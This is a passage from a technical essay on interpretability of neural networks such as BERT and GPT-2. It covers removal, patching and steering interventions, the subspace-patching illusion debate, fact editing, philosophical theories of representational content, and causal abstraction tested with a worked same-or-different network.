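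Elazar and colleagues checked whether their method had also removed unrelated information by giving the model the correct label back as an extra input and retraining its output layer. With the twelve parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. This check is lenient because the label gives the model information about the hidden word that it previously had to infer, which could make up for the loss of unrelated information. They acknowledge that their method may have removed other properties too.

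### Completeness and selectivity

Later studies give the two requirements numerical scores. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. One that removes the target entirely but also destroys most other information, with a selectivity of 0.2, has a reliability of 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.6.

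Improving one score tends to worsen the other. INLP misses information stored non-linearly. A more powerful intervention could address this, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that it may also do more collateral damage, which makes any change in behaviour harder to attribute to the target property. Researchers are still looking for better compromises. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares four methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on Pythia-70m. Its own method, HDMI, changed the target property completely and was usually the most reliable, but an older method was more selective in one test of grammatical agreement.

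### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it, as INLP does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

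One can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation as it was. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

The patched activation has A's value along v and B's values along all directions at right angles to it.

An advantage of patching is that the inserted values come from a real input. But Harding points out that a researcher who patches from "The men with the children" into "The man with the children" assumes that BERT correctly represented "men" as plural and represented everything else in the two sentences the same way. Pairs of sentences that differ in only one property are also rare outside simple grammatical examples.

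In steering, researchers add a fixed multiple of a direction to the activations, h + αv, rather than taking the new value from another input. Li and colleagues (2023) used steering to make a language model's answers more truthful. Because researchers can make α as large as they like, steering may push activations far outside their usual range. It shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses the direction that way. When Solinsky and Pakhomov switched on the feature in Pythia, for example, it promoted plural verbs, although the model did not normally use it for that purpose. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can mislead in the same way, although it looks safer.

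### The subspace-patching illusion

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values and computes its output y from them:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first hidden value varies with x but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

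Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and the dormant value:

1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their values along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Multiplying this difference by v gives the change (2, 2, 0).
4. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output has changed completely, from 1 to 5, as if v carried the input. But patching h₁ alone would not have changed the output, because the output doesn't depend on h₁, and neither would patching h₂ alone, because h₂ is 0 for both inputs. Patching along v changes the output only because it copies part of the difference between the inputs from h₁ into h₂, which the network never does on its own.

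Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. According to earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2023), attention heads in two middle layers signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. A feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, sits between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little.

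Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for the direction in this feed-forward layer that best reversed the signal when patched. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. They then removed the part of each direction that cannot affect the relevant later components, and patched again. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

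| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the feed-forward layer comes from a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole layer, which should transfer any signal it contains, slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the feed-forward layer after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the layer learned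 in training. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two communicating components.

### The reply and what survives

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first apply the removal check to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching along the whole direction changes it to 5. This sound direction therefore loses 80% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

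The size of this loss depends on whether the shortened vector is rescaled. Wu and colleagues patch along the shortened vector itself, (0, 0.4, 0.2), while Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1. With rescaling, the sound direction, h₃, and the illusory direction both keep their full effect, because the output depends on only one direction and both are reduced to it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps 20%. Either way, the check cannot identify the sound direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer's output has 768 dimensions and different directions can leave different remainders.

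Wu and colleagues also describe the small network using rotated axes, one of which is the supposedly illusory direction. In these coordinates the network computes x − x + x, so the new axis carries the input just as well as h₃ does, and another axis cancels it. Makelov and colleagues had discussed this possibility and could not rule it out. They consider it unlikely for GPT-2 because it would require strong signals that cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. They also argue that researchers have good reason to treat attention heads and feed-forward layers as separate units, because the two do different kinds of work.

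Wu and colleagues regard a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They note that a model whose probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half its preference without changing its answer. This is a fair warning about measuring lost preference, but GPT-2 typically starts out favouring the right name by about 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that removes half the preference would be important if the effect were genuine.

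The two teams agree more than their wording suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they switched about 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the feed-forward layer, so both teams locate the signal in the residual stream. However, a search can find a direction that controls the output even though the network does not normally use it, so a successful patch alone does not show that the network uses that direction.

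Researchers also can't identify an illusory patch just by checking whether it creates an activation that no input would produce. The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1) and patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and neither has the form (x, 0, x). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats some departures from normal activations as harmless. The harmful ones can involve a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs and affects behaviour only under the intervention. In the small network, h₂ is such a pathway. Researchers can look for one by recording how the parts that produce the effect behave without any intervention. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because the signal must pass through it to reach later layers.

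### When other parts compensate

An intervention can also understate how much a network relies on a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in language models during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach a network to cope with missing parts.

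Suppose a layer normally adds 3 units to the score of the right answer. When researchers disable it, a later layer adds 2 units more than usual, so the score falls by only 1. They would underestimate the first layer's contribution by two thirds. If the later layer made up all 3 units, they would see no effect and might conclude that the network had not used the first layer. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, where some attention heads act as backups for the heads that copy the name.

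Elazar and colleagues found something similar when they removed information about the twelve parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers. In sentences without hidden words, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. BERT may have a backup, or later layers may have turned the remaining non-linear information back into a linear form, since INLP removes only what a linear probe can read. In both cases, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the network did not use the information.

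Compensation is a problem for the counterfactual test. If a backup takes over completely, the network still succeeds without the information in the first layer, even though that information produced the answer in the normal run. To detect this, Harding suggests measuring an intervention's effect on each following layer in turn. Researchers can pass a middle layer's activation directly to the network's output layer to get a provisional prediction. If these predictions get worse right after the intervention but recover a few layers later, that suggests compensation.

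### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often support a claim about where a network stores something by changing that place and observing the expected change in behaviour. Meng and colleagues (2022) did this with facts. They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that matter when a model recalls, for instance, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They then developed an editing method called ROME, which makes a small change to the weights W of one feed-forward layer:

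W′ = W + abᵀ

The list b determines which activations trigger the change, and a determines what the layer then adds to its output. With suitable values, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and otherwise stays much the same. Tracing and editing both worked in middle layers, which suggested that the facts were stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing it will work. The editing method ROME could change facts even by editing layers where, according to the tracing, the model did not store them.

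Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. The edit can therefore work as the patch does in the small network, by writing the new answer into a dormant pathway that later layers read.

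Wu and colleagues criticise a related experiment in the same paper, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a new direction for each pair of facts. A direction found this way may work only for that pair. This objection does not apply to the comparison with ROME, which starts from ROME's own edits. It is also acceptable for an edit to create a new pathway, since its purpose is to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the old fact was stored at the edited location.

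The problem extends beyond ROME. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the best possible edit at any chosen location by adapting methods for training a model's behaviour. In one example where the evidence for a location had seemed strong, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

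Comparing edits at different locations gives researchers more information than a single successful edit. Hase and colleagues list three questions that remain unanswered when researchers edit only the location they already suspected: whether editing works better where the localisation evidence is stronger, whether that location is necessary for the change, and whether another location would have worked better.

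## Content: which property a structure stands for

A structure can meet Harding's first two criteria and still be mislabeled. Suppose researchers find a unit in BERT whose value is high for singular subjects and low for plural ones, and removing it makes BERT worse at choosing verbs, so they call it a subject-number unit. In most English sentences, though, the last noun before the verb has the same number as the subject, often because it is the subject. If the two agree in 95% of the test sentences, a unit that tracks only the number of that noun will match the subject's number 95% of the time.

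This unit would pass the usual tests. With balanced labels, it carries 0.71 bits of information about the subject's number, out of a possible 1. If BERT relied on this unit alone, it would conjugate 95% of the verbs correctly, and removing the unit would reduce BERT's accuracy to chance.

A unit that tracks the nearest noun can be right about the subject as often as one that tracks the subject but errs at random in 5% of sentences. If the subject and the nearest noun differ in number in 50 of 1,000 sentences, each unit is right in 950. In those 50 sentences, the noisy subject unit is right 47 or 48 times and the nearest-noun unit is never right. The other 950 sentences can show how noisy a unit is, but not which noun it tracks.

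Each rival label needs its own separating sentences:

| Beginning of the sentence | Subject | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man with the child | singular | singular | singular |
| The man with the children | singular | plural | singular |
| The men with the child | plural | singular | plural |
| Near the children, the man | singular | singular | plural |

The second and third sentences distinguish a unit that tracks the subject from one that tracks the nearest noun, but a unit that tracks the first noun would pass on both and fail only on the fourth. If a test set contained only sentences like the second and third, the subject would be singular exactly when the nearest noun was plural, so a probe could score 100% by reading the nearest noun's number and reversing it.

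### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor described the general difficulty in 1987, and Landau and Keren apply it to machine learning. Suppose a brain state represents whatever causes it. Seeing a dog usually causes it, but once, in poor light, a horse does. Intuitively, the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But under this supposition the state's content is "a dog, or a horse in poor light", so the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

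Covariation alone also does not show which link in a causal chain a state represents. When someone sees a dog, the dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes a brain state. That state covaries with the dog, the light and the retinal pattern, so the covariation does not show that it represents the dog in particular.

Both difficulties arise for the unit in BERT. Suppose "The men with the child" puts it in its singular state. The unit may be misrepresenting the subject, or it may be correctly representing something more complicated, such as "the subject is singular, or it is plural and a singular noun follows it". The unit's state may also covary with the noun's ending, its grammatical number and the number of things it refers to. A word like "scissors", which takes a plural verb even for a single pair, helps to separate grammatical number from the number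 of things.

### Causes and correlations

Theories of content differ over which relations determine what a state represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three kinds of theory. On causal theories, a state represents whatever normally causes it. Informational theories rely more on correlations in the current environment, and teleological theories on correlations in the environment where the system evolved or learned.

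For a network, this choice determines which data a researcher should use to train and test probes. The nearest-noun unit matches the subject's number in 95% of ordinary sentences, but in only 50% of a test set where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number in half the sentences. If only the current environment matters, the unit's content could change with the test set, even though the network stays the same.

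*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a stricter definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske: a state carries the information that something is so only if, under suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. The nearest-noun unit makes the subject's number only 95% certain, so it would carry information about the nearest noun but not about the subject. However, units in real networks would seldom carry information under this definition, because they seldom make anything certain. The definition also leaves no room for error, since a state that makes something certain can't be wrong about it.

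Dretske allowed for error by proposing that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can misrepresent later. The closest equivalent for a network is to measure correlations on the last part of its training data. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that Dretske's account assumes a system already organised to acquire the function of responding to the signal. Even if we grant that organisation, the training text contains ambiguities and grammatical mistakes, so few units would meet Dretske's standard of certainty.

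Researchers often label a unit by looking at the inputs that give it its highest values and naming what they have in common. This method amounts to a rough causal theory of content. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed how the method can fail in BERT. A unit's top examples from one dataset suggested a simple concept, but its top examples from another dataset suggested a different one. The same happened with combinations of units. They traced the problem partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences.

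The label a researcher gives a unit based on its top examples can depend on the dataset. Suppose a unit's value is 0.6 × music + 0.8 × dates, where each term measures how strongly a text concerns that topic. The top examples would all be about music in a collection of concert reviews that rarely mention dates, and full of dates in a collection of timetables. A researcher might therefore label the unit "music" or "dates", but neither label predicts its value for a text about the year a song came out. Looking at only the top ten examples from 100,000 sentences also leaves out the other 99,990, where the unit's moderate values may matter to the network too.

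Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. It also studied only neurons that promote a particular next word, which should behave more consistently across contexts. The paper concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. Even then, studying these neurons offers some protection, because their effect on the next word is evidence that does not depend on the top examples.

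### Functions acquired in training

Teleosemantic theories tie a state's content to its function, meaning what evolution or learning favoured it for doing. They disagree about whether a frog's brain represents food or small moving objects. Goldstein and Levinstein report that, for toads, the philosopher Karen Neander thinks the brain state represents small, dark, moving objects. Its function is to respond to them, because toads that did so caught more flies. The philosopher Ruth Millikan starts instead from the state's consumers, the parts of the animal that use it. They benefit only when the object is food, which suggests that the state represents food. A toad that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has therefore misrepresented it on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

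The same choice arises for the unit in BERT. Suppose it responds to the number of the nearest noun, and training preserved it because this usually leads to the right verb. On Neander's theory, the unit represents the nearest noun's number, so its plural response to "The man with the children" is correct, while on Millikan's it represents the subject's number, so the same response is wrong. Sentences whose subject and nearest noun differ in number show which noun the unit tracks, but proponents of the two theories can accept that result and still disagree about what the unit represents. Researchers can avoid some confusion by reporting both which property a unit tracks and which property makes it useful.

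To apply these theories, researchers need evidence about training as well as the finished network. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights depends on how it helps reduce the loss. A researcher could remove the unit from copies of BERT saved during training and measure how much each copy's loss rises on sentences where the nouns agree and on sentences where they differ. This would show which correlation made the unit useful.

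It is less clear which stage of training should count. In one of Harding's examples, BERT first learns to fill in missing words, and researchers then tune it to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A unit that became useful in the first stage may serve a new purpose in the second, even if its own weights hardly change. Harding also asks whether a model acquires functions from examples in a prompt, which change its behaviour without changing its weights. She notes that selection operates on whole models too, since less successful ones soon fall out of use.

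The conference talk *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* raises the more basic doubt that training may not be the kind of learning that can give a state a representational function. Most current networks also have no direct contact with the world, because they learn from texts and photographs that people produced. Their internal states might therefore represent human descriptions of things rather than the things themselves. This matters a good deal for a claim that a language model represents where cities are, but little for a claim about grammatical number, which is a property of text.

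In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson (1987), lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a human being. On classical teleosemantic theories, the duplicate's brain states have no content because they have no history of selection. Landau and Keren describe Nicholas Shea's more moderate view that the duplicate has no settled content at first, but acquires it by interacting with the world and learning from success and failure.

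A network's random weights could happen to match those of the trained BERT. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both networks, yet on the classical theories only the trained one would represent anything. If those theories are right, experiments on a finished network can't by themselves establish what its structures represent.

### What later layers do with it

Researchers can apply consumer-based theories more directly, by measuring what later parts of the network do with a state.

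In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars of light at a certain angle, and to edges between light and dark, than to spots. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, note that researchers generally assumed these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. But boundaries are rare in images, while most neurons in this area prefer bars and edges. The neurons also respond, less strongly, to textures and gradual shading.

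Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out how a surface curves from an image of its shading. The units' receptive fields, the patterns of light that each unit responds to, looked surprisingly like those of the supposed edge and bar detectors in the visual cortex. A researcher who had recorded only the units' responses would probably have called the units edge detectors, although the network used them to compute curvature.

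A small calculation shows how one unit can fit both descriptions. Suppose a unit takes the brightness of three neighbouring points and computes

value = −b₁ + 2b₂ − b₃

The unit outputs 2 for a bright bar on a dark background, with brightness (0, 1, 0). It outputs 0 for a steady slope in brightness, (1, 2, 3), and 0.2 for a gentle hump, (0.5, 0.6, 0.5). The unit responds most to the bar, but over smoothly shaded surfaces it measures curvature in brightness. *Qualitative shape from shading* likewise notes that the neurons Hubel and Wiesel discovered can also be regarded as detectors of curvature in brightness. This differs from the curvature of the surface, because brightness also depends on the direction of the light.

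Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that researchers must also study a unit's "projective field", its connections to later units. Their result shows that the evidence for calling neurons in the visual cortex edge detectors also fits at least one other function, though it does not prove that those neurons compute curvature. They knew the right answer for their network because they had chosen its task, but researchers can seldom learn the function of a single unit in a language model this way.

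A structure's effects on later layers can also leave its content ambiguous. If a unit in BERT always promotes "waves" over "wave", its content might be "the subject is singular" or an instruction to produce a singular verb. To tell which, researchers could check whether the unit affects another choice that depends on the subject's number. In "The man with the children hurt …", the subject's number decides between "himself" and "themselves", and the verb doesn't reveal that number because "hurt" has the same form for singular and plural subjects. A unit that carries the subject's number could affect this choice too, while a unit that only selects verb endings should not. If different later layers use the unit for different purposes, a consumer-based theory may imply that it has several contents.

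### Structural correspondence

According to structural theories, a set of internal states represents a domain because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers have applied these theories to both language models and earlier networks. To apply such a theory, a researcher would, for example, compare the distances between a model's activations for colour words with the similarities that people see between the colours.

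Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested for such structure in GPT-3, a language model trained only on text. They gave the model 60 examples from a limited part of the colour range, each pairing a colour's name with its amounts of red, green and blue, and then asked it to name colours from another part. According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, the right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when Patel and Pavlick paired names and colours at random. When they rotated the colour space, so that every name went with a wrong colour but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%.

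This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned how colours relate to one another, because it is unlikely to have memorised the rotated pairs. But the result also illustrates the main weakness of structural theories. The structure fits the rotated colours as well as the real ones, so only the 60 examples determined which colours the names referred to. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several domains can share a structure, and suggest adding other conditions to the structural ones. The problem is worst for simple properties. Grammatical number has only two values, so its structure matches that of any other two-valued property, including grammatical number with the labels swapped.

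*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that structure determines content, without any outside convention to assign it. Its decoder used only the pattern of connections to identify which class each output unit of a network stood for, and was 100% accurate for networks trained with dropout. This shows that connections can contain enough information to match units to a set of classes. It is less clear that they would rule out every other domain with the same structure, as a full answer to the disjunction problem requires.

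### Conceptual role

In conceptual-role theories, what a state represents depends on its role in reasoning. A state represents "singular" if it combines with other states in the right ways. For example, it might lead to "waves" with one verb, to "himself" with another, and to "one" when the network is asked how many men there are. A researcher would change the state and check whether the whole pattern of inferences changes with it.

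Most of the evidence so far comes from behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Musker and Pavlick (2023), who gave GPT-4 short stories about objects and asked whether words such as "mop" applied to the objects. People's judgements depend more on an object's shape and use than on the purpose its maker intended, and GPT-4 showed much the same pattern. But Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude that the model contains a matching causal model of mops, since they studied only its answers.

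These theories have trouble when a system makes only some of the expected inferences. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a language model handles a statement of the form "A is B" but fails on "B is A". It is hard to say how many such inferences a model must make before one of its states represents that A and B are the same. Describing a state's role also involves naming the other states it interacts with, and their contents are just as uncertain.

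A related approach starts with an algorithm that the network may be carrying out, and takes a structure to stand for the same thing as the variable it matches in that algorithm.

### Testing for misrepresentation

Harding's third criterion offers a way to test a proposed content against the network's mistakes. Suppose BERT completes "The man with the children … at us" and gives "waves" a probability of only 30%. A researcher suspects that an activation misrepresents the subject as plural. Harding would have her move the activation towards the truth, with an intervention a that satisfies

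D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

Here p is the true label, g is a probe and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The inequality must hold for every successful and plausible probe. The control condition still applies, so probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. If a probe gives the true label, "singular", a probability of 20%, the divergence is 2.32 bits. Raising the probability to 90% reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. If BERT now gives "waves" a probability of 85%, the activation had misrepresented the subject's number. If "waves" stays at 30%, something else caused the error.

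Researchers can approximate this intervention by changing the activation in small steps that reduce the probe's loss:

h ← h − α × (gradient of the loss with respect to h)

The number α sets the size of each step. Studies have generally used a single probe for this, while Harding's definition requires all plausible ones. Patching is a poor substitute because it shows what happens when the activation has its value from a different sentence. To explain why BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the activation had represented "waltzes" correctly in that sentence.

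Taken literally, Harding's definition counts too much as misrepresentation. If the probes already give "singular" a probability of 80% for a singular subject, raising it to 99% may well improve the output. By the definition, the original activation then misrepresented the subject, even though the probes already favored the correct value. Harding does treat representation as a matter of degree, but a researcher who wants to explain an outright error should also check that the original decoded value was wrong.

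The test alone also can't determine which label is right. If the unit tracks the nearest noun and BERT uses it to choose the verb, then "The man with the children" puts the unit in its plural state and BERT produces "wave". Moving the unit towards singular corrects the verb, so by this test the unit misrepresented the subject. But the plural state was correct for the nearest noun, "children", and the intervention made it incorrect. To choose between the labels, a researcher has to look at the pattern of errors. A unit that is wrong about the subject in all 50 separating sentences is better described as tracking the nearest noun, while one that is wrong in two or three probably tracks the subject and occasionally misrepresents it.

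*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition that any adequate theory of content must meet, not as a principle that determines content. Wu requires more than Harding does. For Wu, a state counts as wrong only if the failure is one for the system itself, not just a mismatch that an observer notices. In Harding's test, the standard comes from the task, which the researcher chooses. When BERT fills in a missing word, that standard at least shaped its weights, but on a new task it may be only the researcher's.

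### Yetman's case against the criterion

Yetman leaves out misrepresentation. He gives four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient but doesn't claim are necessary. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. The causal condition limits what a state can represent. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody who navigates with the map does anything related to the ink, so the map doesn't represent it.

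Yetman disputes Harding's view that misrepresentation explains failures, arguing that a representation can be accurate without leading to success, and can lead to success without being accurate. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do perfectly well by staying on them. Whether a representation leads to success depends on the procedure that uses it, so representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. He adds that knowledge is a representational state that can never be false.

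These cases do count against Harding's test. Suppose BERT's later layers applied the wrong rule and turned "singular" into "wave". An activation that wrongly encoded "man" as plural would then produce "waves", and correcting it would make the answer wrong. The test would miss this misrepresentation, as well as an error that doesn't affect the task, like a wrong side street on the driver's map.

These arguments are less effective against the criterion itself, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The map with the wrong side streets misrepresents them, and the accurate map could have been wrong. The argument from knowledge is also weak, because a state that counts as knowledge could have been false if the world had been different.

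Leaving out the criterion also makes it unclear whether the nearest-noun unit represents the subject. The unit carries 0.71 bits of information about the subject's number, BERT can exploit that information, and the unit causes BERT to choose the right verb in 95% of sentences. On Yetman's account, the answer depends on whether this behaviour is robust, but he sets no threshold for robustness. Checking where the unit goes wrong is a more definite way to compare the two labels.

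On Harding's account, activations represent a property relative to a particular task. Yetman also objects that this makes representations explain too little. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they could get from any point in the city to any other. Likewise, if BERT represents the subject's number, this should help explain its behaviour on many tasks that involve number.

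Yetman is right about what a general claim should explain, but an experiment always uses particular tasks. For example, Elazar and colleagues' results for phrase boundaries depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict. Landau and Keren question whether it makes sense to assess content without reference to any task. Harding's version is therefore safer for reporting a single experiment, and researchers can work towards Yetman's by adding tasks. If a unit affects only the choice between "wave" and "waves", the evidence supports a claim about verb agreement. If the unit also affects the choice between "himself" and "themselves", and still follows the subject when the nearest noun differs in number, researchers have much better grounds for saying that it represents the subject's number.

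## Mechanism: whether the network carries out a given algorithm

The tests so far concern one structure and one property at a time. The claim that a network carries out an algorithm is broader, because an algorithm has several variables, an order for computing them, and rules for how each depends on the others. If the claim is right, it also suggests that each structure represents the same thing as the matching variable in the algorithm.

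Correct outputs can't establish that a network carries out a given algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Researchers test the intermediate steps by checking for causal abstraction, which holds when interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

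### The same-or-different task

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain the idea with a task from psychology. A child or an animal sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

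One possible algorithm is a circuit with three gates. The inputs A₁ to A₄ stand for the four objects and are each 0 or 1. Every gate gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not:

B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)
C = same(B₁, B₂)

An alternative circuit could compare the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether the two results are equal. When each object is 0 or 1, both circuits output yes exactly when the number of 1s is even, so they agree on all 16 possible inputs. Researchers can tell which circuit a network follows only by intervening on the network.

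### An interchange intervention by hand

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for the task, with two hidden layers of four units each. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second hidden layer and the output compute

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
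k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)
k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no. If the first two objects are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If the objects differ, one of them is 1. The proposed alignment therefore matches B₁ with h₁ and h₂ together, where B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal. It matches B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

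An interchange intervention is activation patching carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base input and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source input, and transfer B₂ from the source to the base. In the circuit, the base gives B₁ = 1 and the source gives B₂ = 1, so the predicted answer is yes. In the network, the researcher copies h₃ and h₄:

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
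|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| Source | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| Base with h₃ and h₄ from the source | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |

The patched network outputs yes, as the circuit predicts, even though without patching it outputs no for each of the two inputs. The 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources give 256 such experiments for B₂ and another 256 for B₁, and the network's output matches the circuit's in all of them.

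The rival circuit predicts the network's output less well. In this circuit, h₃ and h₄ would record whether the second and fourth objects match. With (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 1, 1) as the source, the circuit would predict no, because the second and fourth objects differ in the source, but the network outputs yes.

The general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. For the network to carry out the algorithm, running the altered network and translating the result must give the same values as running the altered algorithm.

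This equation guarantees agreement, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A constructive abstraction does specify this, by assigning each variable its own block of units, with no overlap between blocks. The small network meets this stricter condition.

### What the middle variable represents

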